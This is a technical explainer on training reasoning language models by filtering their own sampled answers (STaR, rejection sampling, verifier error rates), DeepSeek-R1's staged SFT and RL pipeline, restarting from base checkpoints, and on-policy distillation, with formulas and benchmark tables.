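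$$q(o) = \frac{\pi_0(o)\,\mathbf{1}[o\text{ accepted}]}{p},$$

where the bold 1 equals 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. Correct answers keep their proportions to one another and take over all the probability that wrong answers used to have. This is the ideal RL result with its penalty β shrunk to zero.

Filtering can reproduce the ideal result for other values of β too. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), which studies diffusion models rather than language models, gives the general rule. In the notation used here, each sample is accepted with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, this rule keeps every right answer and about 13.5% of the wrong ones. If 1% of the sampled answers are right, about 7% of the kept answers are right, which matches the pass rate after one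 ideal round of RL with that β. In practice, trainers drop all the wrong answers.

The KL divergence of *q* from π₀ is log(1/p), which measures how much the model can learn from the selection. It is 4.3 bits at a pass rate of 5%, 1 bit at 50%, and zero for a problem that the model always solves. Similarly, *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* notes that a person who picks one output out of 1,024 adds at most 10 bits. It also points out that selection stores computation, because a model trained on the best of *n* attempts learns to do in one attempt what previously took *n*.

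All of this requires at least one accepted answer. At a pass rate of 5%, 16 samples contain a correct answer with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%,$$

so the trainer gets nothing from 44% of such problems. The average yield is 0.8 correct answers per problem. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance of at least one falls to 15%.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave this method its best-known early form. STaR is short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They started from GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of problems with known answers but no written reasoning. Each iteration goes like this:

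1. Put a few worked examples in front of each problem and have the model write its reasoning and an answer, once, at a low temperature.
2. Keep the reasoning if the answer is right.
3. For each problem it got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask again for the reasoning. If the new attempt ends at the correct answer, store it without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.
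4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept, and use the result to write the next set.

Step 3, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, is there because the loop otherwise stops when the model can't solve any new training problems. The trainer gives the model the correct answer from the answer key as a hint, and the model can then work backwards to plausible reasoning. This lets the trainer use problems for which none of the model's sampled answers were correct.

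| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five options each. The 72.5% accuracy almost matches the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, but Zelikman and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best iteration and to report its accuracy. On GSM8K, the hints made little difference and accounted for only 0.5% of the training set's problems.

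Hints helped much more with arithmetic. In one iteration, they raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model generally had to get good at adding numbers of one length before it made progress on the next. After 16 iterations, accuracy on sums of one- to five-digit numbers was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written working.

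Two of STaR's failures matter for later recipes. The smaller GPT-2 couldn't improve even on arithmetic, because it solved too few problems to learn from. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced the hints with more samples at higher temperatures (0.5 or 0.7), the models performed worse than with no hints. More of the correct answers came after bad reasoning, and in arithmetic the written steps eventually became meaningless.

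Many later versions drop the hints and draw more samples instead. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) turned the hints off for maths because hints made results clearly worse. Hints are less necessary with a stronger starting model, which already has a usable pass rate on most problems. STaR and ReST-EM return to the base model for each round, but not all later versions do. According to Koh and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, another Chinese reasoning model from 2025, include a STaR stage in pipelines built around RL, partly to deal with reasoning that is too long or mixes languages.

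### Choosing problems, samples and filters

A current recipe starts by choosing problems. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, stress that the same problem can be out of reach for one model, useful to a second and trivial for a third. Trainers therefore measure pass rates with the model they are training. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains agents to search the web, runs each query four times and keeps the queries with at least one success and one failure. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) samples at least four answers per problem from the current SFT checkpoint at temperature 1 and keeps a problem only if it has at least two successes and two failures.

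With only four samples, these rules are noisy. The second rule requires exactly two successes, and a problem with a true pass rate of 50% meets it only 37.5% of the time. A problem with a 5% pass rate meets it 1.4% of the time, compared with 19% for the looser rule. The strict rule protects against flukes but excludes most of the hard problems unless the trainer takes more samples.

Some developers also divide the problems between SFT and RL. For software repair, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts most tasks into the SFT data only if at least four of eight sampled repairs are sufficiently similar to the reference repair. It saves harder tasks for RL if at least one of the eight has some similarity to the reference. This makes sense if imitation works best with many good examples and RL can make use of rare ones.

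The number of samples can vary with a problem's difficulty. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a scheme in which every problem gets, for example, 2 attempts, those still unsolved get 10, and those unsolved after that get 100. Most of the computing time then goes to the hard problems.

Researchers then filter the sampled answers. *ReThinker* (2026), a system for scientific questions, first uses a judging model to discard wrong answers. It then checks the format, including whether the model used its tools a reasonable number of times, removes near-duplicates and rebalances the set. Finally, it discards answers whose reasoning contradicts the output. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains weather-reporting agents, rejects runs that never call the tool the question requires, even if the answer is right, but keeps runs in which the model made an error in its own code and fixed it. Such runs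 are useful, according to Li and colleagues, because a dataset of only flawless runs gives an agent no examples of recovering from errors.

Reasoning quality is the hardest thing to check. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show a model the true answer and have it correct its failed solution, similar to STaR's hint. They then delete the final answer from the corrected solution, ask the model to finish it again, and discard the solution if the reasoning no longer leads to the right answer. This catches some solutions that merely add the known answer at the end, though a plausible but false argument could pass.

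### Keeping easy problems from taking over

If the trainer keeps every correct answer, easy problems dominate the data. Suppose a set has 100 problems with a pass rate of 90% and 100 with a pass rate of 5%. Sixteen samples per problem give about 1,440 correct answers to the easy problems and 80 to the hard ones, so the hard problems supply only 5% of the data. Keeping at most two correct answers per problem leaves 200 easy answers and about 75 hard ones, which raises the hard problems' share to 27%.

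Recent work often keeps at most two runs per query. *Zephyrus-R1* does this, preferring runs with fewer errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. *ActICL* (2026) trains each model on its own runs, at most two per query, to keep the training data within behaviour the model can already reach. *SlimSearcher* keeps the most efficient correct run for each query instead of a random one. Choosing the shortest or most efficient run also changes what the student learns, because different kinds of answer no longer appear in the proportions the old model produced. The student should become more efficient, but it may lose longer methods that a harder problem might need.

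A cap limits the number of answers kept for easy problems but doesn't add any for hard ones. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a widely used dataset, made by sampling every problem equally often, had no new answers for 51.1% of the hardest problems in MATH. They tried two remedies. One keeps sampling until every problem has 40 correct answers, and the other collects more correct answers for harder problems, up to 192. Both stop at a maximum number of attempts. They sampled from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an RL checkpoint, which produced a correct answer to over 90% of test problems within about a hundred tries. Models trained on either set did better on average over six benchmarks than models trained on the same number of examples from equal sampling.

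The imbalance also persists over time. In one run of ordinary STaR, Koh and colleagues found that easy problems entered training 10 to 13 times in ten iterations and hard ones once or twice. Their method prioritizes problems the model hasn't tried recently and, among those, problems with low pass rates, but it favours hard problems less while the model is weak. Without this restraint, favouring hard problems raised the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning by 9% on average, as judged by GPT-4o. The full method achieved the best accuracy on all six of their test sets and used 58.6% less training computation on average than the most accurate alternative.

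### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones. The share of the kept answers that are wrong is then

$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{p\,(1-b) + (1-p)\,a}.$$

With *b* = 0 it comes out as follows:

| True pass rate | Wrong share if 2% of wrong answers pass | Wrong share if 10% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 9% |
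| 5% | 28% | 66% |
| 1% | 66% | 91% |

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a thousand samples will contain about 10 right answers and 990 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers will keep about 20 of them, twice as many as the right ones. On a problem the model solves half the time, only about 2% of the answers the same verifier accepts will be wrong. Taking more samples of the same problem doesn't help, since the numbers of right and wrong answers accepted grow in proportion. Giving unsolved problems a hundred attempts adds training data from the problems where the largest share of accepted answers is wrong.

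Rao and colleagues tested this by having human experts recheck accepted answers. On problems that needed only two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, the experts judged 28% of the accepted answers to be false. The figure was 35% for problems that needed three or four attempts and 49% for those that needed five to eight. Two judging models found only 24% and 13% in the last group, so a second automatic check would have missed at least half of the false answers. Rao and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer. Drawing 16 samples per problem instead of 2 produced three times as many pairs, but the average score on five maths benchmarks was 20.7 instead of 21.7. The extra pairs clearly didn't improve the score, though the difference is small and the method isn't plain SFT.

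The error rates *a* and *b* depend on the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects measurements from 58 studies. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At a pass rate of 5%, 88% of the answers kept by the language model would be wrong, compared with 95% without selection. The filter multiplies the odds of a right answer by (1−b)/a, which is about 2.5 for the language model. A rule-based checker checks only the final answer, however, so a lucky guess still passes. On the five-option questions that STaR trained on, random guessing succeeds one time in five. If the model could reason its way to an answer 20% of the time and guessed otherwise, 44% of the kept answers would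 be lucky guesses with worthless reasoning.

RL copes better with random errors of this kind. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with a clean verifier, 47.8% when the verifier wrongly rejected 10% of correct answers, and 46.8% when it wrongly accepted 10% of incorrect ones. False accepts did more harm, but both effects were small. RL samples new answers at every step, so small improvements can accumulate. A student trained on a fixed set of kept answers doesn't get new ones, so if 28% of the set is wrong and the student fits it perfectly, it will be wrong 28% of the time.

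Errors with a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct value is 10,000 or more. Selection increases the share of these wrong answers by the same factor as correct ones, and the student can learn to make the same error.

Fine-tuning on selected answers can also fail to help. In *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), training Qwen3-4B on 5,000 of its own sampled programs that had passed a strong test suite raised pass@5 and pass@10 but lowered pass@1 somewhat. Training it on 5,000 randomly chosen samples lowered pass@1 more. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) trained a model to reorder lists of recommendations, using the model's own successful attempts and keeping at most one of eight samples per prompt. The 8-billion-parameter version improved on the development set,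 but its test score fell from 0.237 to 0.211. The filter checked mainly that the right item came first, which can also happen by luck.

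## Fine-tuning on the kept answers and starting reinforcement learning again

The trainer fine-tunes an earlier copy of the model on the filtered answers, then restarts RL from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning transfers only part of what the checkpoint that generated the answers had learned, so the next RL stage has to make up for the rest.

### What the SFT loss carries across

For a set *D* of prompts *x* with kept answers *y*, each made of tokens y₁ to y_T, SFT minimises

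$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid x,\,y_{<t}\big)\right],$$

where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before y_t. At each position the student receives the prompt and the answer so far, and the loss depends only on the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. A token with a probability of 99% adds 0.01 to the loss, one with 50% adds 0.69, and one with 1% adds 4.6. The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the probability it already has, so training mostly changes the tokens that the student would not have written.

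A teacher and student with the same base model probably agree on most tokens, so they differ mainly where RL changed the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during the first RL run it describes. Fine-tuning on such answers strongly pushes the student to stop and check a line where the teacher did but the student would have carried on.

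But the text records only the chosen token at each position, without the probabilities of the alternatives. The filter has removed the wrong answers, so the student gets no examples of what to avoid. The teacher also wrote every partial answer that the student learns to continue. Suppose that once in 10,000 tokens the student writes something the teacher never would. DeepSeek's kept maths answers average 6,094 tokens, so about 46% of student answers of that length would contain at least one such slip. At one slip per 1,000 tokens, nearly all of them would. After a slip, the student has to continue a text unlike any in its training data. It may have learned how the teacher recovers from mistakes, but it hasn't practised recovering from the mistakes it makes itself.

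The problem is easiest to see in navigation. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for robots, Tencent first collected routes from a program that always takes the shortest path. A student trained only on those routes has no examples of how to recover from a wrong turn. Tencent therefore collected a second set, in which the student steered part of the time while the program kept recording the correct next moves. If the shortest route had *T* steps, the program steered at step *t* with probability 1 − 0.5^{t/T}, which is zero at the start and one half at step *T*. The student could therefore make mistakes early in a route, and the data included the moves needed to correct them.

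Nobody has a program that can give the right next token for every half-finished proof. One substitute is a teacher that scores the student's own text token by token, which the next section covers. Another is RL, because the student writes whole answers itself and the trainer reinforces those in which it recovers from mistakes.

### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls DeepSeek-R1 the clearest documentation of a recipe for training reasoning models. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. The recipe has five steps:

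1. Run GRPO directly on the base model, with rewards for a correct final answer and a correct format. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, and pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The result is R1-Zero.
2. Sample answers from R1-Zero to several thousand prompts, keep the correct and readable ones, and rewrite them in a conversational style. Fine-tune the base model on these "cold-start" examples to get a checkpoint called Dev1.
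3. Run GRPO on Dev1, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language, to get Dev2.
4. Sample several answers per prompt from Dev2 and keep the correct ones, about 600,000 examples. Add about 200,000 on writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, mostly from the data pipeline of the chat model DeepSeek-V3. Fine-tune the base model on the whole set to get Dev3.
5. Run RL on Dev3 for 1,700 steps. The result is DeepSeek-R1.

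DeepSeek skipped SFT in step 1 because it suspected that human-written solutions, which often leave out checking and reconsidering, would limit what the model explored. R1-Zero did learn to reason at length, but it mixed English and Chinese, its answers were hard to read, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek added step 2 mainly for the benefit of users. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural first-person style, a language model rewrote more of it following their example, and people checked the results. Sources differ on how much data this produced. DeepSeek reports "thousands" of examples and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports more than 100,000, while *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the model, notes that the exact composition is unknown.

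In step 3, DeepSeek set GRPO's clip limit ε to 10, so training stops pushing a token's probability up only once it reaches 11 times its old value. With a typical ε, training stops pushing once the probability has risen by a few tenths of its old value. DeepSeek found that a low limit removes the learning signal for many tokens, and that a high one can make training unstable.

For step 4, DeepSeek also used questions that no fixed rule could mark, and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the answers with a reference. DeepSeek removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The final set has 804,745 examples, about half of them in maths and a quarter in programming. General tasks make up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens, because reasoning answers are much longer. The loss is summed over tokens, so general tasks have less weight in training than their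 share of the examples unless the trainer reweights them.

Sources also disagree about where step 4 starts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the SFT as a continuation from the RL checkpoint. DeepSeek's own list of training settings gives DeepSeek-V3-Base as the starting point for both SFT stages, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls the stage a "re-start". Starting from the base model means that the finished model's weights have been through only the last 1,700 steps of RL, and that what was learned in the two earlier RL runs reached it only through text in the training data.

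Turning those discoveries into SFT data took 5,000 GPU-hours, about 3% of the total. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000, and the later training stages together took 41,000.

### What each stage gained and cost

DeepSeek tested every checkpoint along the way:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 (after SFT) | Dev2 (after RL) | Dev3 (after SFT) | R1 (after RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
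| CNMO 2024, Chinese olympiad maths | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating, programming contests | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval, following format instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
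| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The cold-start model scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on following instructions, but 19 points lower on AIME and 30 lower on CNMO. DeepSeek attributes the lower scores to the small size of the cold-start set. Even so, the small set was enough to transfer roughly 70% of R1-Zero's AIME gain over the base model, which had started at 15.6%.

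RL then brought Dev2 to within four points of R1-Zero on AIME, but Dev2 stayed 14 points behind on CNMO. It's hard to tell how much of this gap is due to the earlier SFT, because shorter training and the language reward may also have contributed. All of R1's later stages together used well under half of R1-Zero's computing time, and the language reward slightly reduced coding performance when DeepSeek tested it separately on a 7-billion-parameter model.

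The step from Dev2 to Dev3 is the cleanest test of this part of the loop, since Dev2 wrote most of the data that Dev3 learned from. Dev3 did slightly better than Dev2 on AIME, CNMO and Codeforces. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem, so chance in the sampling accounts for only about one point, but AIME 2024 has just 30 problems. It is safer to conclude that Dev3 got no worse at competition maths than that it gained four points. The large gain on Aider-Polyglot probably comes from the software-engineering data that DeepSeek had added to the set.

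Both SFT stages hurt factual recall. The SimpleQA score fell from 30.3 to 17.8 after the cold start and from 28.2 to 24.9 at Dev3. The score on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge exam, fell by 7.1 points and then by 5.5. RL recovered nearly all of the loss both times. RL on maths, code and logic is a poor way to teach obscure facts, so SFT had probably made the facts harder to retrieve without erasing them.

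The final RL stage helped most on the preference tests. DeepSeek calls its effect on maths and code marginal, which is fair for AIME but not for the Codeforces rating, which rose by 283 points. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7 for this stage because answers became incoherent at higher temperatures. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps. The helpfulness reward came from a model trained on DeepSeek-V3's comparisons of pairs of answers. When DeepSeek trained longer on such a reward, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

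Retraining from the base model twice made DeepSeek-R1 far more usable than R1-Zero and much better at programming, but it did not improve every skill that the first RL run had developed. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 9 points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and 4 points lower on GPQA Diamond.

### Going back or carrying on

DeepSeek could have fine-tuned Dev2 in step 4 instead of the base model, but a model learns little from its own kept answers. At a pass rate of 75%, selection adds only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.4 bits, per answer, so most of the new material for Dev2 would have been the 200,000 general examples. Starting from the base model takes more training because it has to learn the reasoning from scratch.

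If both versions fitted the data equally well, they would behave alike on prompts similar to those in the set. On other prompts, the version that carried on would keep the effects of RL, good or bad, while the restarted version would behave as pretraining left it. Carrying on therefore makes sense if the old checkpoint has useful skills that are missing from the data, and restarting makes sense if RL has done damage that nobody can fully list. A restarted model can still pick up unwanted habits from the kept answers, as a later section describes.

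Tencent started training *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* with SFT that included a few tens of thousands of worked reasoning examples, just enough to get the model into the habit of reasoning before it answers. RL then made the reasoning reliable. After RL, Tencent went back to the checkpoint from before the SFT. It argues that fine-tuning the RL checkpoint further would have carried over the narrow range of behaviour that RL leaves a model with.

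For similar reasons, Tencent sampled new answers from the RL checkpoint instead of reusing those the model had written during RL, which mixed sound and spurious reasoning. It took queries from its broad SFT collection, where each had an answer but no reasoning, and drew four new attempts at each. The collection was balanced across the skills Tencent wanted, so the new data covered them too. Sampling also took less compute than using more RL to get reasoning on so many queries.

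Tencent then applied three filters. The answer had to score well enough on the reward used in RL. A judging model rejected reasoning that was incoherent, repetitive or not grounded in the image. Finally, queries on which the kept attempts agreed were favoured, to guard against lucky guesses. The drawback of this last filter is that it also favours easy queries, where agreement is more common. At a pass rate of 90%, all four attempts are correct 66% of the time, compared with only 6% at a pass rate of 50%.

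Tencent kept about one million examples. It trained the pretraining checkpoint on them together with the remaining direct answers, so that the model would learn to reason at length and still be able to answer briefly. Tencent ran this cycle once, which it considered enough.

In the second RL stage, Tencent trained two specialist models from the same restarted checkpoint and merged their weights, because a single model would have had to compromise between two kinds of task. Some tasks, such as pointing at an object or estimating a distance, give partial credit for close answers and favour short, decisive responses. Others, such as multiple choice or putting events in order, are mostly scored as right or wrong and benefit from longer reasoning.

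The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for a smaller predecessor and 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, a model of comparable size. Tencent and DeepSeek both had sensible reasons to restart, but their results don't show how much it helped. Tencent also changed the underlying language model and much of the data, and DeepSeek's table has no column for a Dev2 that continued training without restarting.

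### How fine-tuning can prepare a model for RL

In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested whether SFT on a model's own text helps the RL that follows. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They generated the SFT data with the model as released, before any further RL, so the experiment covers only the second half of the loop.

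The researchers wanted several different solutions to each problem, so they took a list of approaches, such as working backwards from the goal or splitting a problem into simpler ones, from the mathematician George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*. For each question in the GSM8K training set and each approach, they gave the model a description of the approach and four worked examples, then sampled 128 solutions. A rule-based checker kept the correct solutions, and a reward model picked the one that best followed the approach. This left 7,112 questions with up to 64 solutions each. They fine-tuned copies of the model on different numbers of solutions per question, then ran GRPO on each copy. For comparison, they also ran GRPO on the original model and on a copy trained with one iteration of STaR.

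Averaged over six sets of competition problems, the results in per cent were:

| Starting point for RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 11.1 | 46.3 | 44.2 |
| One iteration of STaR | 13.0 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| 16 approaches per question | 11.3 | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| 64 approaches per question | 11.5 | 48.2 | 47.6 |

Judged by pass@1 before RL, STaR looks like the best preparation. After RL, the copies that had learned many approaches solved more problems within 64 attempts. RL lowered the untouched model's pass@64 by about two points, the same kind of narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found, but it did not lower the score of the copy with 16 approaches. That copy led the untouched model by 1.4 points before RL and 3.9 afterwards, so most of its final lead came from avoiding this loss. The benefit was smaller with fewer attempts.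 On MATH-500, pass@2 after RL was 56.5% for the untouched model, 58.1% after STaR and 59.7% with 32 approaches.

RRV and colleagues explain this by looking at a single update to a single token. Let η be the learning rate and *A* the advantage of the answer. If the model gives the sampled token nearly all the probability and leaves only ε for everything else, one update changes the token's probability by about

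$$\Delta\pi \approx \eta A\,\epsilon^2 .$$

If *N* tokens share the probability equally, the change is about

$$\Delta\pi \approx \eta A\,\frac{1}{N}\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big).$$

With ε = 0.01, the first expression gives 0.0001 ηA. With two equal options, the second gives 0.25 ηA, which is 2,500 times as much. A model that is certain how to begin a solution therefore hardly changes when that beginning fails, while a model with several plausible options changes more and moves most of the failed option's lost probability to the others. As *N* grows, each step gets smaller, which keeps the model from settling on one approach too early. The formulas treat each token's score as freely adjustable, but a real network shares its weights across all positions, so they explain the direction of the effect better than its size.

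The same mechanism would encourage a model to switch approaches partway through a solution. A judging model checked for this in one solution to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. With 16 approaches per question, 7 solutions (23.3%) combined more than one approach before RL, and 17 (56.7%) did afterwards.

RRV and colleagues ran three further experiments to narrow down the cause. With the data fixed at 7,408 solutions, training on 16 approaches to each of 463 questions gave results about 7% better, in relative terms, than training on one solution to each of 7,408 questions. When they trained on solutions that followed the approaches but ended in wrong answers, RL gave lower scores on all six benchmarks than RL on the untouched model, so variety helps only if the solutions are correct. Finally, they replaced the model's own solutions with 16 per question from QwQ-32B, a much stronger reasoning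 model. Those solutions were less varied, and pass@64 after RL was lower.

Using 16 approaches gave better results after RL than using 64, so more variety isn't always better. RRV and colleagues suspect that the group size, which was also 16, matters because a group can then cover most of the approaches the model knows. They saw a similar match with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where groups of eight worked best with about eight approaches. The experiments are small. The model wrote the "self-generated" solutions, but Pólya's list, the worked examples and a separate reward model determined which kinds of solution it wrote and kept.

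### When fine-tuning goes on too long

SFT can also prepare a model for RL by teaching it basic skills, such as writing commands in the required format. In *T²PO*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained agents to shop on a simulated website and do chores in a simulated household. At each of many steps, the agent has to reason and then issue one command in an exact format. Without SFT, a model often gets the format wrong, and the environment can't carry out the command.

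Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of "rejective fine-tuning" before RL, which is SFT on the model's own attempts that scored above a threshold. When they left out only this stage, the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate at shopping fell from 81.6% to 61.3%. SFT alone wasn't enough, though. The model completed 26.6% of the purchases with only SFT, compared with 68.6% when ordinary GRPO followed rejective fine-tuning. The gap was much smaller on a score that gives partial credit, at 70.9 against 80.0, so the SFT-only agent often came close to completing a purchase but failed.

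More passes over the kept attempts continued to lower the SFT loss, but Wang and colleagues found that too many weakened the model's general reasoning and made the RL that followed less effective. They therefore allowed at most five passes, a rule of thumb for their models and tasks. They give no measurements of the decline.

The finding fits the arithmetic of a single update. Each SFT pass pushes the probabilities of the kept tokens closer to 1. If the probability ε left for all other tokens shrinks from 10% to 1%, an update to a dominant token shrinks a hundredfold. The sampled answers also become more alike, so fewer groups have the mixed results that GRPO needs. The trainer can't detect this from a falling SFT loss. Pass@k on fresh problems, or the share of groups with mixed results, is a better guide to when to stop SFT and start RL.

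## Earlier and sibling checkpoints as token-by-token teachers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token, so the student gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes. It gets no such practice if it learns only from text the teacher wrote. The teacher can be an earlier checkpoint that still has skills the student has lost, or a sibling that started from the same checkpoint as the student and then specialised through RL.

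### One step of the method

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 guide from an AI company, describes a training step that goes like this:

1. The student answers a prompt, and the software records the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher processes the finished answer in one pass. It writes nothing, but it returns the probability that it would have given to each of those tokens.
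3. The trainer compares the two probabilities at each token. It makes the token more likely if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower.
4. The updated student writes the next batch.

The quantity to minimise is the reverse KL divergence. Let s_t be the prompt together with the student's answer up to position *t*, π_θ the student and π_T the teacher. Then

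$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)}{\pi_T(v\mid s_t)}\right],$$

where the inner sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. At a single position, with s_t held fixed, the gradient of the inner sum is

$$\sum_v \nabla\pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)} \;+\; \sum_v \nabla\pi_\theta(v).$$

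The second sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. In the first, ∇π equals π∇log π, so the sum is an average over tokens that the student itself would write. The trainer can therefore estimate it from the one token *y_t* that the student did write, and treat it as an ordinary RL update with the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

This needs no verifier and no group of answers to compare, so a trainer with working GRPO code only has to replace the advantage. Holding s_t fixed ignores how a token affects the rest of the answer, but Thinking Machines tried including later tokens and saw no improvement.

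Suppose the question is 2 + 3 × 4, and the student writes "First add 2 and 3 to get 5, then multiply by 4 to get 20". For three of its tokens, the numbers might look like this:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| "add" | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| "20" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Training makes "First" more likely and "add" much less likely. It leaves "20" unchanged because any competent model would write that wrong answer after adding 2 and 3 first. GRPO would give all three tokens the same negative advantage. Thinking Machines show the same pattern in a real answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not to the wrong final answer.

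The ideal result of RL, derived earlier, shows why a teacher trained from the student's own starting point can locate mistakes in this way. Let W(s) be the average of e^{r/β} over all the ways in which the starting model might finish a partial answer *s*. The ideal teacher's probability for the next token *y* is then π₀(y|s) · W(s,y)/W(s), and a student that still equals π₀ gets the advantage

$$A = \log W(s,y) - \log W(s).$$

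This measures how much the token raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer. With β = 0.5, a token that cuts that chance from 50% to 5% scores about −1.16. Once the outcome is certain, every later token scores zero. RL gives one reward for the whole answer, and the trained teacher distributes it across the tokens that affected the outcome. Real RL only approximates this ideal, so the scores are noisier in practice.

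Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with RL for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original base model, which matches the return to an early checkpoint in the training loop. The student reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation also works with smaller batches and shorter answers, so they estimate that it takes 50 to 100 times less compute than RL. In another test, they trained the student on 5,120 sampled answers to a single calculus problem, and it still came close to the teacher's AIME score. These savings apply only to copying a skill, and the RL that discovers it still requires its own compute.

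### Restoring what later training erased

Thinking Machines also wanted an assistant that knew their internal documents. They started from Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on the documents. To protect its existing behaviour, they mixed in general chat prompts with answers that Qwen3-8B wrote. No mixture preserved the model's full score on IF-eval, which tests instruction following. They then ran on-policy distillation on the chat prompts, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

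| Model | Questions about the documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

The last step recovered four of the six points lost to the mixed fine-tuning. It didn't erase the new knowledge, although the teacher had never been trained on the documents. A likely reason is that the teacher scored only answers to chat prompts, so the student wasn't trained to match the teacher on questions about the documents. The student's score on those questions rose by five points. The teacher can't have supplied the facts, so the student had probably become better at using what it had already learned.

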